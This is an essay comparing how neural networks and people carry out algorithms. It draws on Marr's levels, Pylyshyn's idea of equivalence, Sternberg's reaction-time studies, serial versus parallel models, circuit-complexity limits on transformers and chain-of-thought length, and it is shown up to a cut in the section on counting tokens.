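# Mechanistic interpretability as access to the algorithms that neural networks run

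## What would it take for a network and a person to use the same algorithm?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what procedure a trained neural network follows when it produces an answer. Researchers do this by recording the network's internal activity and changing parts of it. Psychologists have worked on the same problem in people for much longer. They cannot observe a person's procedure for adding two numbers directly in the brain, so they infer it from how long people take and what mistakes they make. With both kinds of results for one task, researchers can ask whether a network and a person do it in the same way, though the answer depends a good deal on what "the same way" means.

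A child may work out 8 + 3 by counting on from eight (nine, ten, eleven), while most adults recall the answer. Both methods give the same answer to every sum that both people can do, so correct answers alone don't show which method someone used. But counting on takes one step for each unit of the smaller number, three for 8 + 3 and eight for 9 + 8, while recall need not follow that pattern. The mistakes should differ too. Someone who counts can easily end up one too high or too low, while someone who recalls can retrieve the wrong fact, such as 24, the answer to 8 × 3.

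### Marr's three levels

The usual terms for this difference come from the vision researcher David Marr. Marr (1982) held that fully understanding any machine that processes information requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The computational level covers what a machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits the rules of shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these rules define addition, so a register that multiplied prices would be computing the wrong thing. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators leave out the "why". Their example is a group of brainstem cells that turns signals for the eye's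 velocity into signals for its position. The cells compute an integral because the distance an eye has moved is the integral of its velocity.

The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps a system uses to compute a function. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, 100101 or XXXVII. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary notation does the same for powers of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. The choice of notation narrows the choice of algorithm but does not determine it. With decimal digits, one can add the rightmost column, carry when the sum exceeds nine and move left, but other methods exist. Counting on and recalling a fact are different algorithms for computing the same function.

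The implementation level covers the physical parts, and Marr's main point about it was that one algorithm can run in very different materials. A child who adds from right to left and carries "may be using the same algorithm" as the wires and transistors of the cash register. Two engineers ran the standard unbeatable method for tic-tac-toe on a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set.

Bechtel and Shagrir stress that these are levels of analysis, not levels of larger and smaller parts. On their account, an algorithm is a pattern of organisation that mechanisms with different components can share. If they couldn't share one, there would be little point in comparing a network with a person, since nobody expects chips and neurons to match.

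### Weak and strong equivalence

In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn calls a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the person's outputs given the inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm that produces them. Dawson (2022), in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, splits strong equivalence into three conditions: the two systems have the same input-output mapping, use the same algorithm to produce it, and run that algorithm on the same functional architecture.

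The functional architecture of a system is the set of built-in operations that make up all its algorithms. The system's physics carries out each of these operations directly, without a further program. Pylyshyn illustrates the idea with an electro-mechanical calculator that prints its results. If the printing is faint, the explanation is electrical. If logarithms of large numbers take longer than logarithms of small ones, while sums always take the same time, the explanation is the algorithm. If the last digit is sometimes off by one, the likely cause is the architecture, for example the size of the registers that hold the numbers. Register size is not a physical property, because calculators made of quite different parts could share it. Computers and people differ in their functional architecture. A computer does arithmetic in binary, with operations such as shifting digits, because those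 are the operations built into it.

A regular pattern in behaviour can be a poor guide to architecture. Pylyshyn imagines a box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, and the order is reversed only after one particular longer signal. The box is sending English words in Morse code, where a double pulse is the letter i, a single pulse is e, and the longer signal is c, so the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box is given German words instead, the pattern disappears even though the wiring is unchanged. In *Computation and cognition* (1980), Pylyshyn turned this into a criterion for people, that a function belongs to the fixed architecture only if goals, beliefs and knowledge cannot alter it.

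Conversation programs show that weak equivalence, in which two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, is little evidence that they use the same algorithm. In 1972 psychiatrists could not reliably distinguish conversations with PARRY, a program that simulated paranoia, from conversations with human patients. An earlier program, ELIZA, convinced some users that it was human by fitting their sentences into templates. Dawson concludes that comparing only inputs and outputs cannot validate a theory of how people think.

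Pylyshyn's third condition is hard to apply to Marr's child and cash register. Both add column by column and carry, but within a column the child recalls a fact or counts on fingers, while the register's circuits do something else. Their algorithms match only if "add two digits" counts as one basic step. The same problem will arise in comparing a network and a person. Nobody has established what the basic operations of the human mind are (Pylyshyn calls this the most fundamental problem in cognitive science), so nobody can yet check full strong equivalence for any pair that includes a person. Researchers can still check whether one description, at a stated level of detail, corresponds to real steps in both systems. Formal criteria for sameness are attempts to make that check precise.

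### Why the procedure might matter

Some philosophers think that whether a system has a mind depends partly on how it produces its answers. In the 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block calls this view psychologism and defends it with an imaginary machine.

Block imagines a machine that converses with a judge by typing for an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Suppose a vast team of programmers has listed every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would have replied. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on. The machine will reply sensibly to anything,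 but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of all its clever remarks beforehand.

Nobody could build Block's machine. A typist working at sixty words a minute produces 3,600 words in an hour, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^14,400 different strings of that length, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. But Block's argument only requires that the machine be possible in principle. If something without intelligence could match everything an intelligent being says and would say, then being able to converse sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

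Block also imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. Psychologism excludes at least one kind of processing but does not rule out the others, and Block admits that he cannot say exactly what "richness" the table lacks. So, for all Block has shown, a network could be intelligent without being strongly equivalent to a person on any task.

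Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes as an opponent, wrote that if a Martian or a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of the language as rightly as we credit a human speaker. This would hold even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. On this view, all that matters is weak equivalence extended to everything the system would do. A defender of this view then has to say either that the giant table knows English or that something in the table's conversation shows that it doesn't. David Chalmers's thesis of computational sufficiency, which Egan describes in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, gives weight to the inside of a system but none to its material. It holds that the right kind of computational structure is enough for a mind. A table of canned replies need not have that structure, however good its replies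 are.

Alex Grzankowski brought the dispute to language models. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft gave OpenAI's GPT-4 many tasks inspired by psychology and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, objects that such tests are convincing because of background knowledge. When a child passes a test of whether she understands false beliefs, we already know that her brain resembles an adult's. Evolutionary biology and brain research provide some similar support for crows. We have no comparable background knowledge about a language model, and its training data include a large part of the internet.

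Grzankowski also worries about mimicry. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century, tapped out the answers to sums by picking up unintended cues from people who knew them. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus listens in on a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers each in the other's place. Unlike Block's rigid table, the octopus is flexible, but Grzankowski still denies that it knows English, because the meaning of the signals plays no part in how it handles them. He argues that we can only tell whether a language model is in the same position by looking at what its internal states represent and whether it uses them because of what they represent.

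The horse is an awkward example for Grzankowski, as he partly concedes, because investigators exposed Hans with better behavioural tests. They varied whether the questioner knew the answer, and did not need to study the horse's internal workings. Behavioural testing fails in principle only against something like Block's table. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models are not literally such tables, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. A more ordinary worry is that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, for instance because the test questions were in its training data. To address this, Millière and Buckner recommend combining well-controlled behavioural experiments with causal study of the model's internals. Grzankowski's argument seems to support a similarly limited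 conclusion, since it counts strongly against using tests designed for children without adapting them, but less strongly against behavioural evidence in general.

### The parts of a transformer

The networks in question are nearly always transformers, the design that underlies modern language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers whose values it learned in training.

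From then on, every position in the text has its own running vector, which a stack of layers updates one layer at a time. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward part. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. For position *i*, it gives each position *j* up to and including *i* a weight *a*(*i*, *j*), with the weights summing to one. It then adds the sum over *j* of *a*(*i*, *j*) · *W* · *x*(*j*) to the running vector at *i*, where *x*(*j*) is the running vector at *j* and *W* is a table of numbers learned in training. The weights depend on the vectors, so the same head can draw on different words in different sentences. The feed-forward part passes each running vector separately through a small network of artificial neurons and adds the result back. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the combined effect with the word "bat", whose vector may begin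 with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass goes through as many for 8 + 3 as for 4,817 + 2,956. To perform more steps in sequence, the model has to generate more tokens, as it does in a chain of thought, the text it writes for itself before it answers.

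In one sense, a language model's algorithm is this series of multiplications and additions, and engineers understand both the software and the chips that run it. But the same series describes every transformer of the same shape, including those that cannot add. Anything that might resemble counting on, recall or carrying is in the billions of learned numbers, which no programmer chose. The goal of training does not reveal it either. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, but Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that predicting tokens is all the model does.

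Researchers describe what they find in the learned numbers in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity in a network that stands for something, such as a number or a rhyme. It can span many neurons, and one neuron can be part of many features. A circuit is the set of parts and connections in a network that produces a given behaviour. The circuit for adding two numbers might include the heads that bring both numbers to the position where the answer will appear, and the neurons that combine them.

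### From outside and from inside

An investigator can look for a system's algorithm from outside or from inside. The outside method uses complexity profiles. The investigator makes the task harder in a controlled way, records how time, steps or errors change, and rules out the algorithms that predict a different curve. Reaction times are the classic measure, and Pylyshyn was confident that psychologists could discover the process in the mind this way "without opening it up". The inside method is to find the circuit, alter its parts to see how they affect the output, and state what each part computes.

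Researchers disagree about which of Marr's levels the study of a network's internals belongs to. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) place reaction times and error patterns at the algorithmic level, and circuits at the implementation level, alongside neuroscience. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also places the strength of mechanistic interpretability at the implementation level, but treats the algorithmic level as where behavioural and mechanistic work meet. The second view fits the practice better. A list of heads and connections describes the implementation, and researchers can get an algorithm from it only by showing what the parts represent and how one step feeds the next.

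Marr advised "extreme caution" in drawing conclusions about algorithms from recordings of nerve cells, above all before one knows what information the system needs to represent. He thought perceptual experiments bore more directly on the algorithm, since different algorithms fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Such evidence persuaded him and Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* is less hopeful about evidence from outside the brain, and argues that research into human computational procedures has to be done together with research into the brain processes that realise them.

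In practice, comparing a network's algorithm with a person's depends largely on what researchers can access. Psychologists have had to study human algorithms mostly through behaviour. If a network's weights are public, a researcher can read and change every number in every forward pass. Many of the leading models are not public, however, and Ku and colleagues observe that anyone outside the companies that own them can often study only their behaviour, which leaves computer scientists in the same position as psychologists.

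## How do psychologists infer an algorithm from complexity profiles?

A complexity profile can rule out an algorithm only if the algorithm predicts a definite curve. If each step takes about the same time, the predicted time for a task of difficulty *s* is

*T*(*s*) = *a* + *c* · *k*(*s*)

Here *k*(*s*) is the number of steps the algorithm needs, *c* is the time one step takes, and *a* is the time taken by everything that doesn't depend on difficulty, such as seeing the question and pressing a key. For a child who adds by counting on from the larger number, *k* should equal the smaller number, and psychologists have tested this prediction. They don't know *a* or *c* in advance and choose the values that fit best, so they distinguish the candidate algorithms mainly by the shape of the curve.

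### Donders's subtraction

In *The speed of mental processes* (1868), the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used reaction times to measure how long a mental operation lasts. In his simple task, a person pressed a key when they felt a mild shock to the foot. In his choice task, the shock could come to either foot, and the person pressed one key for the left and another for the right. Donders reasoned that the tasks differed only in the need to decide, so subtracting the simple task's time from the choice task's time would show how long the decision took. For example, if the simple task took 200 milliseconds and the choice task took 270, the decision would have taken 70 milliseconds.

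*Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* lists two assumptions behind the subtraction: each stage of processing starts only after the previous one has finished, and adding a stage doesn't change the others. The second assumption, called pure insertion, is easy to doubt. Someone who knows which key to press can get that finger ready before the shock arrives, but someone who has to choose can't, so the choice task may slow the movement as well as add a decision. By the 1890s critics such as Oswald Külpe had questioned both assumptions, and the method fell out of favour.

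### Sternberg's memory search

Sternberg's *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966) avoided assuming pure insertion by keeping the stages the same and varying the amount of work in one of them. Eight students each saw lists of one to six digits, one digit at a time. Two seconds after each list ended, a warning signal came on, followed by a test digit. The student pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not, then tried to recall the whole list in order. Rewards encouraged students to respond quickly with few mistakes, and they pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials.

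The average time rose in a nearly straight line as the list got longer. The best-fitting line was 397 milliseconds plus 38 for each digit in the list, and it accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another. On this account, each comparison takes 38 milliseconds, and the other 397 cover reading the digit, pulling the lever and anything else that does not depend on the length of the list.

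A person searching in this way could stop at a match (a self-terminating search) or always continue to the end of the list (an exhaustive search). When the test digit is absent and the correct answer is "no", both searches make *s* comparisons for a list of *s* digits. When it is present and the correct answer is "yes", an exhaustive search still makes *s* comparisons, but a self-terminating search makes one if the match comes first, two if it comes second, and so on, for an average of (*s* + 1)/2. For six digits, that average is 3.5. So if people stopped at a match, and "no" answers slowed by 38 milliseconds per digit, "yes" answers should have slowed by only 19 milliseconds per digit.

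"Yes" and "no" answers slowed at almost the same rate as the lists grew. For lists of two to six digits, their slopes differed by 3.1 milliseconds per digit, with a standard error of 3.2. One-digit lists were an exception, with "yes" answers about 50 milliseconds faster than "no" answers, and including them raises the difference in slope to 9.6 milliseconds per digit. In a second experiment, Sternberg gave six people a fixed set of one, two or four digits for many trials. The fitted line for response time was 369 milliseconds plus 38 per digit, and the slopes for "yes" and "no" differed by only 1.6. Sternberg concluded that the search is exhaustive.

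Sternberg pointed out that checking whether a match has occurred might be slow and might interrupt the search each time. If so, it would be quicker to search the whole list and check once at the end, even though the search continues after finding the answer.

The slope can also be used to check people's reports of how they do the task. The participants reported silently rehearsing the digits, but 38 milliseconds per digit is about 26 digits a second, roughly four times as fast as anyone can silently say the digits' names. Sternberg thought rehearsal was a separate process that keeps the list in memory. He also reported that the curve didn't change when people had to remember extra material irrelevant to the answer, so the rise seems to come from searching the list, not from holding it in memory.

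### Errors and intermediate states

Sternberg's curves are an example of what Pylyshyn calls relative complexity evidence. If a theory of the human algorithm is right, the problems that take the most steps in the theory should be hardest for people. Pylyshyn recognises two other kinds of evidence that go beyond matching inputs with outputs: the particular mistakes people make and the states they pass through before reaching an answer.

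Error rates can also measure difficulty, but the kinds of mistakes people make are often more informative. People who briefly remember a list of words confuse words that sound alike, even when they read the list, which suggests that they store it by sound. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* also describes how people who see a letter only for a moment mistake E for F or L more often than the reverse. We would expect this if people recognise a letter by collecting its strokes, because missing the bottom stroke of an E leaves an F, but missing a stroke of an F cannot produce an E. A theory in which people match whole letter shapes would need an extra assumption to explain the asymmetry.

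Evidence about intermediate states comes mostly from asking people to think aloud. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who pioneered computer models of human problem solving, gave people the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. A solver might begin by saying that two fives make ten, so T is 0 and there is a 1 to carry. From one person's recorded remarks, Newell and Simon drew a graph of 238 states of knowledge, including the places where he gave up on an idea and went back. They then wrote a program of 14 rules, each of which performed an action when its condition appeared in memory. The program accounted for about 80% of the person's graph. A program that tried every assignment of digits in turn would also solve the puzzle, but it would account for much less of the graph.

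However, people do not always know how they reached an answer. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that participants in a range of experiments failed to mention things that had demonstrably affected their responses. People who only read a description of the experiments and guessed what they would have thought gave the same explanations. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants were also guessing, from general ideas about what influences people. K. Anders Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that reports are more trustworthy when people describe a deliberate process while carrying it out. Their argument supports thinking aloud for puzzles like DONALD + GERALD, but not for Sternberg's task, where the whole search takes a fraction of a second.

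### Different algorithms with the same curve

Sternberg knew that response times could rise with the number of digits even if people started all the comparisons at once. If the comparisons run independently and take varying amounts of time, and the person answers when the slowest one ends, then adding comparisons is likely to lengthen the wait. When each comparison lasts *m* on average and the times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait for *s* digits is *m*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*s*). A second digit adds half of *m* but a sixth adds only a sixth of it, so the curve flattens, whereas Sternberg's was straight. His times also grew faster than a mathematical upper limit on the growth of such waits, which holds for any distribution.

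The argument rules out independent parallel comparisons, but not other kinds. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, complains that many psychologists overlooked this. For example, the comparisons might share a limited supply of mental effort. Suppose the whole supply can complete one comparison in 38 milliseconds. With six digits, each comparison gets a sixth of the supply and takes six times as long, so all six finish together after 228 milliseconds, the same time six comparisons in a row would take. "Yes" and "no" answers also slow at the same rate. The problem remains even though real durations vary. Townsend showed in the early 1970s that serial models and parallel models of this kind can each reproduce the other's curves, and he and others later proved that this holds for wide classes of both.

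A steadily rising curve therefore shows mainly that capacity is limited, while a flat curve can be evidence against a serial process. People find a single red object among green ones equally quickly however many green ones there are, which is hard to explain if they inspect the objects one by one. If the target is a red circle among red squares and green circles, search time rises with the number of objects. Anne Treisman took this rise as evidence that attention moves from place to place in series. Townsend lists her among the researchers who defended the serial interpretation as simpler, but he doubts that it always is. According to *Cognitive Architectures*, Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin found that practice can flatten the curve in search tasks where the same items are always the targets. To Townsend, it seems simpler to suppose that a parallel process gained capacity than that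 a serial process became parallel.

One better test uses two experimental changes, each of which slows a different part of the process. Suppose the process has two parts that take 100 milliseconds each, and each change lengthens its part to 150. The table gives the total time in milliseconds.

| How the parts run | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 200 | 250 | 300 |
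| Together, answer when both end | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Together, answer when either ends | 100 | 100 | 150 |

In the serial case, the two delays add up. If the parts run in parallel and the person waits for both, the second delay adds less time when the first is present, because the person was already waiting. If the person needs only the first part to finish, each delay adds more time when the other is present. When durations vary from trial to trial, these differences are less sharp but go in the same directions. Townsend and others proved results of this kind for large classes of models, so an experimenter can sometimes distinguish serial from parallel processing from reaction times alone.

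The method depends on each change affecting only one part, and the table also assumes that the parallel parts run independently. If they share a supply of effort, and all of it goes to whichever part is unfinished, then extra work on either part adds to the total just as it does in series. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, therefore recommend considering four questions together: whether the parts run in series or in parallel, when the search stops, whether the parts affect one another, and how capacity changes with load. Researchers have often confused these questions with one another. Sternberg's experiment gave stronger evidence about when the search stops than about whether it is serial or parallel, because the halved slope was a distinctive prediction of stopping early in a serial search.

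Even so, not everyone seems to search the list in the same way. *Effect of a simple experimental control* (2008) compared people who had to recall the digits after answering, as Sternberg's participants did, with people who did not. The recall group was slower, and its "yes" curve had a different shape. *Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (2009) found signs of exhaustive search only when recall was required, and then only in some participants. Others seemed to stop at a match, or to compare all the digits at once with limited resources. Sternberg was still defending exhaustive serial search for his original procedures half a century after proposing it. But an average curve can hide a mixture of algorithms, so researchers need to check that people use the same algorithm before comparing it with a machine's.

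### Mental images

In 1978 the psychologist John R. Anderson argued that representations raise a similar problem. Psychologists were then disputing whether people hold mental images in a picture-like form or as descriptions. One theory might say that people decide whether two letters match by rotating a mental picture of one of them. A rival theory can replace the picture with a list of statements about where each line lies, and the rotation with a rule for rewriting the statements. If every picture has its own description, some rewriting rule will always give the same answers as the rotation. That rule is equivalent to translating the description back into a picture, rotating it, and translating the result into a description. In symbols, the rule is *h P h*⁻¹, where *h* translates pictures into descriptions and *P* is the operation on pictures. A change in the process can therefore make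 up for a change in the representation. Anderson concluded that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute, though physiological evidence might.

Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth each published a reply the following year. The construction requires translating back and forth, which takes steps. A system that really worked this way would have more to do than one that rotated pictures, and its response times might well show the difference. The rival theory's defenders can avoid this by treating the whole rewriting rule as a single basic operation, but that is a claim about the functional architecture, and the same operation ought to show up in other tasks. If they need a new basic operation for each new result, their theory is much less convincing than one that explains many results with a few. So Anderson's argument seems right about any single task, but weaker against theories that have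 to cover many tasks with the same operations.

Pylyshyn had a different worry about the imagery experiments. Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, picture it, and focus on one place. When he named a second place, they pressed a button when they "arrived" there in their mental image. The further apart the places were on the map, the longer people took. Kosslyn took this as evidence that mental images are spatial by their nature, so that crossing a greater distance must take longer. But people know that longer journeys take more time. If they understood the instructions as a request to imagine travelling, their response times may have reflected that knowledge instead of any basic operation.

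Pylyshyn's remedy is the test of cognitive penetrability, which applies his criterion that beliefs and goals cannot alter the fixed architecture. The experimenter measures a function, changes what the participants believe or want in a relevant way, and measures again. Liam Bannon first repeated Kosslyn's result. When he then changed the instructions so that people only had to give the compass bearing of the second place from the first, the effect of distance disappeared.

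Bannon's result is strong evidence that people can use a mental map without taking longer over greater distances. It is weaker evidence about what Kosslyn's participants did, because the new question may have led people to use a different method. Someone can know that one place is north of another without scanning anything. Sternberg's curve is harder to explain by what his participants knew, since they were trying to answer as fast as they could and would hardly have known to add 38 milliseconds per digit. But if requiring recall changes how people search the list, the search as a whole is not part of the architecture either, though the single comparison within it might be.

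### Does the inference need facts about the brain?

Inferring an algorithm from reaction times depends on what the times measure. *The Place of Time in Cognition* distinguishes three views that Pylyshyn considered. The first is that reaction times are one more output that a theory must reproduce. The second is that they directly measure how long mental operations last, which is how Sternberg treated his slope. Pylyshyn rejected both and took the third view, that reaction times help in choosing between algorithms. This works only if an algorithm with more steps generally takes longer to run.

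In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller argues that psychologists are not entitled to that assumption without facts about the brain. He considers rival theories that match a person's outputs perfectly but pass through different states. One program might finish a calculation by adding *n*, for example, and another by adding 2*n* and then subtracting *n*. Since the rivals match all the person's outputs, they match the person's mistakes too, so errors cannot separate them. Verbal reports are too coarse, even if they are accurate. A logician may notice that a rule applies, but many different sequences of smaller steps could lie behind the noticing. Nor can psychologists simply choose the most economical algorithm, Buller adds, because Sternberg's exhaustive search suggests that the brain is not always economical. (Sternberg's own explanation, that stopping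 to check might cost more than it saves, makes this a doubtful example.)

The remaining evidence is how long people take to solve a problem. Buller imagines two theories about the same two problems. In the first theory, problem 1 needs more steps than problem 2, and in the second it needs fewer. If people take longer over problem 1, defenders of the second theory can still reply that the steps for problem 2, though more numerous, run on faster brain processes. Buller thinks nothing rules this reply out under token physicalism, the view that every mental step is some brain event but that steps of one kind need not be brain events of one kind. Type physicalism ties each kind of step to one kind of brain process, so if problem 1 needs all the steps of problem 2 and some more, it must take longer. If the two problems have no steps in common, then even under type physicalism the theorists have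 to state which brain process carries out each step and how long it lasts.

Buller's rival theories are more alike than real ones. In a note, he says that the psychologist Myra Smith told him competing theories never agree completely about behaviour. He grants this and replies that he is interested in the logic of confirmation. But his case against error evidence then holds only because he has stipulated that the rival theories predict the same errors. In addition problems, counting up from one of the numbers leads to different mistakes than recalling the answer, so a psychologist can tell the two methods apart without knowing anything about neurons.

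The argument about time is also too strong for a case like Sternberg's. A self-terminating search predicts that "yes" answers slow half as much as "no" answers, however long a comparison lasts, provided that its average length is the same on both kinds of trial. This requires less than type physicalism does, because a comparison could run on any of several brain processes, some faster than others, as long as the mixture stayed the same. Buller answers appeals of this kind by saying that token physicalism gives no reason to expect such regularity. That may be true, but scientists can observe a regularity before anyone can explain it, and Sternberg found nearly the same slope with two different procedures.

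Buller's conclusion is more persuasive where rival theories predict the same curve, as a serial search and a parallel search with shared effort can. One study of brain activity gives evidence against some other theories but does not decide between these two. In *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (2016), Anderson, Zhang and colleagues looked for brief peaks in the brain's electrical activity while people did a recognition task. They took each peak to mark the start of a stage, and estimated from the peaks how many stages there were and how long each lasted on every trial. They reported that the extra time for larger sets fell in a late stage, in which people compare and decide. That counts against a theory in which larger sets slow an earlier stage, such as taking in the test item. But a serial search and a parallel one with shared effort would both lengthen the late stage.

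## What do complexity profiles show about language models?

A model that answers 8 + 3 and 9 + 8 with a single token each, without writing anything first, takes the same number of serial steps for both, because every forward pass has the same number of layers. The number of steps *k*(*s*) in the formula for reaction times is therefore constant, and the curve is flat whether the network adds by counting on, by recall or in some other way.

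Timing the forward pass doesn't help much. A longer text needs more arithmetic, but chips do much of it in parallel, so the time depends heavily on the hardware. For this reason, MIT researchers comparing people with language models decided against measuring processing time, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025).

### Memory scanning in a single pass

In Sternberg's task, people decide whether a test digit was in a short list, and they slow down steadily as the list gets longer. A transformer has no need to. Suppose it reads a start marker, the list 3, 7, 1, 9, 4, 6 and then the test digit 7. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give the standard equations for how an attention head sets its weights. From the running vector at each position the head computes a query, a key and a value. At the position of the test digit, *i*, it compares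 the query with the key at every position *j*:

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*(*i*) · *k*(*j*) / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors. The head then converts the scores into weights:

*a*(*i*, *j*) = exp(score(*i*, *j*)) / Σ exp(score(*i*, *m*)), summed over all positions *m*

It uses these weights to add up the values. No score depends on any other, so the network can compute them all at once.

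Suppose a head gives a score of 10 to a list digit that matches the test digit, 0 to one that doesn't, and 5 to the start marker. (Scores can depend on position, so the head can exclude the test digit itself.) If the test digit is 7 and the list of six contains a 7, that 7 gets a weight of *e*¹⁰/(*e*¹⁰ + *e*⁵ + 5), or about 99%. If 7 is missing, the start marker gets *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 6), or about 96%. If the marker's value stands for "no" and the list digits' values stand for "yes", the weighted sum is almost purely one or the other, and later layers can turn it into an answer. The head needs one layer for this, whether the list has one digit or six.

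The weights do change with the length of the list. With a thousand digits and no match, the start marker would get only 13% of the weight, and the network would probably give the wrong answer unless its scores were further apart. Errors can therefore rise with difficulty even when the number of steps is fixed.

A flat curve is evidence against a search that inspects items one at a time in people, but not in a forward pass, because a network could compare two digits in each of three successive layers without making the pass longer. The curve can rise only if the model writes out its search. If the model wrote one line per digit and stopped at a match, each extra digit would add about half as many lines on "yes" trials as on "no" trials. Sternberg looked for this pattern in people and did not find it.

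### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Computer scientists study the limits of a single pass by comparing transformers with logic circuits, in which simple gates feed into one another. These are different from the circuits that interpretability researchers look for in trained networks. The depth of a logic circuit is the length of the longest path from input to output, which measures how many steps must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that logic circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

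A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the proof, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small logic circuit of fixed depth, using majority gates for the averaging in attention. The combined circuit also has fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) finds that a fixed-depth network would probably have to widen faster than any polynomial in the input's length to solve problems outside TC⁰, whereas letting the depth grow slowly is probably enough.

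One problem that seems out of reach is deciding whether two points in a network are connected by a path of lines, the example used in *Let Me Think!* (2025). The obvious method follows lines from point to point, and each step depends on the one before. Limits like this are uncertain because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. Some limits have been proved without assuming that it is. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with the first such proof for transformers with several layers that generate text.

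These theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, so they imply little about short problems. A model with eighty layers can carry out eighty serial steps in one pass. TC⁰ also contains addition and multiplication of whole numbers of any length, so a transformer does not in principle have to write out its working to add, though training may not find a method that fits into one pass.

How far a chain of thought lifts the limit on serial steps depends on the chain's length. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length leaves the transformer inside TC⁰, while chains of polynomial length allow a slightly idealised transformer to solve exactly the problems in PTIME. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has nowhere to store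 the tape, but its tokens can record every move and every symbol written. To find the next symbol to read, the transformer adds up the moves to work out where the machine is, looks back to the last time the machine was there, and copies the symbol it wrote.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites a 2021 experiment in which a model with six billion parameters got 20.6% of school mathematics problems right when it wrote out its working, and 5.2% when researchers trained it to give only the answer.

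The number of steps a task needs also depends on the architecture. Suppose a text says that Ann's key is with Bob, Bob's is with Carl, and so on, and the question requires following *k* such links. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that, for a lookup task of this kind, a transformer with one layer needs a chain of thought at least *k* tokens long, unless the network is very large compared with the text. A deeper network can use one layer to connect each name to the next, and the following layer to combine pairs of these connections, which reaches two links away. Further layers reach four links and then eight. So eight links might take eight written steps in the one-layer network and four layers in the deeper one. A person would presumably follow the links one by one, more like the shallow network than the deep one.

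### Counting tokens

A chain of thought can grow with a problem's difficulty, so its length is an obvious substitute for reaction time. Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains before they answer, mostly by rewarding correct answers. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same problems, timed the people and counted the models' tokens. The final version of the study covered seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning, and puzzles that require inferring how one coloured grid turns into another.

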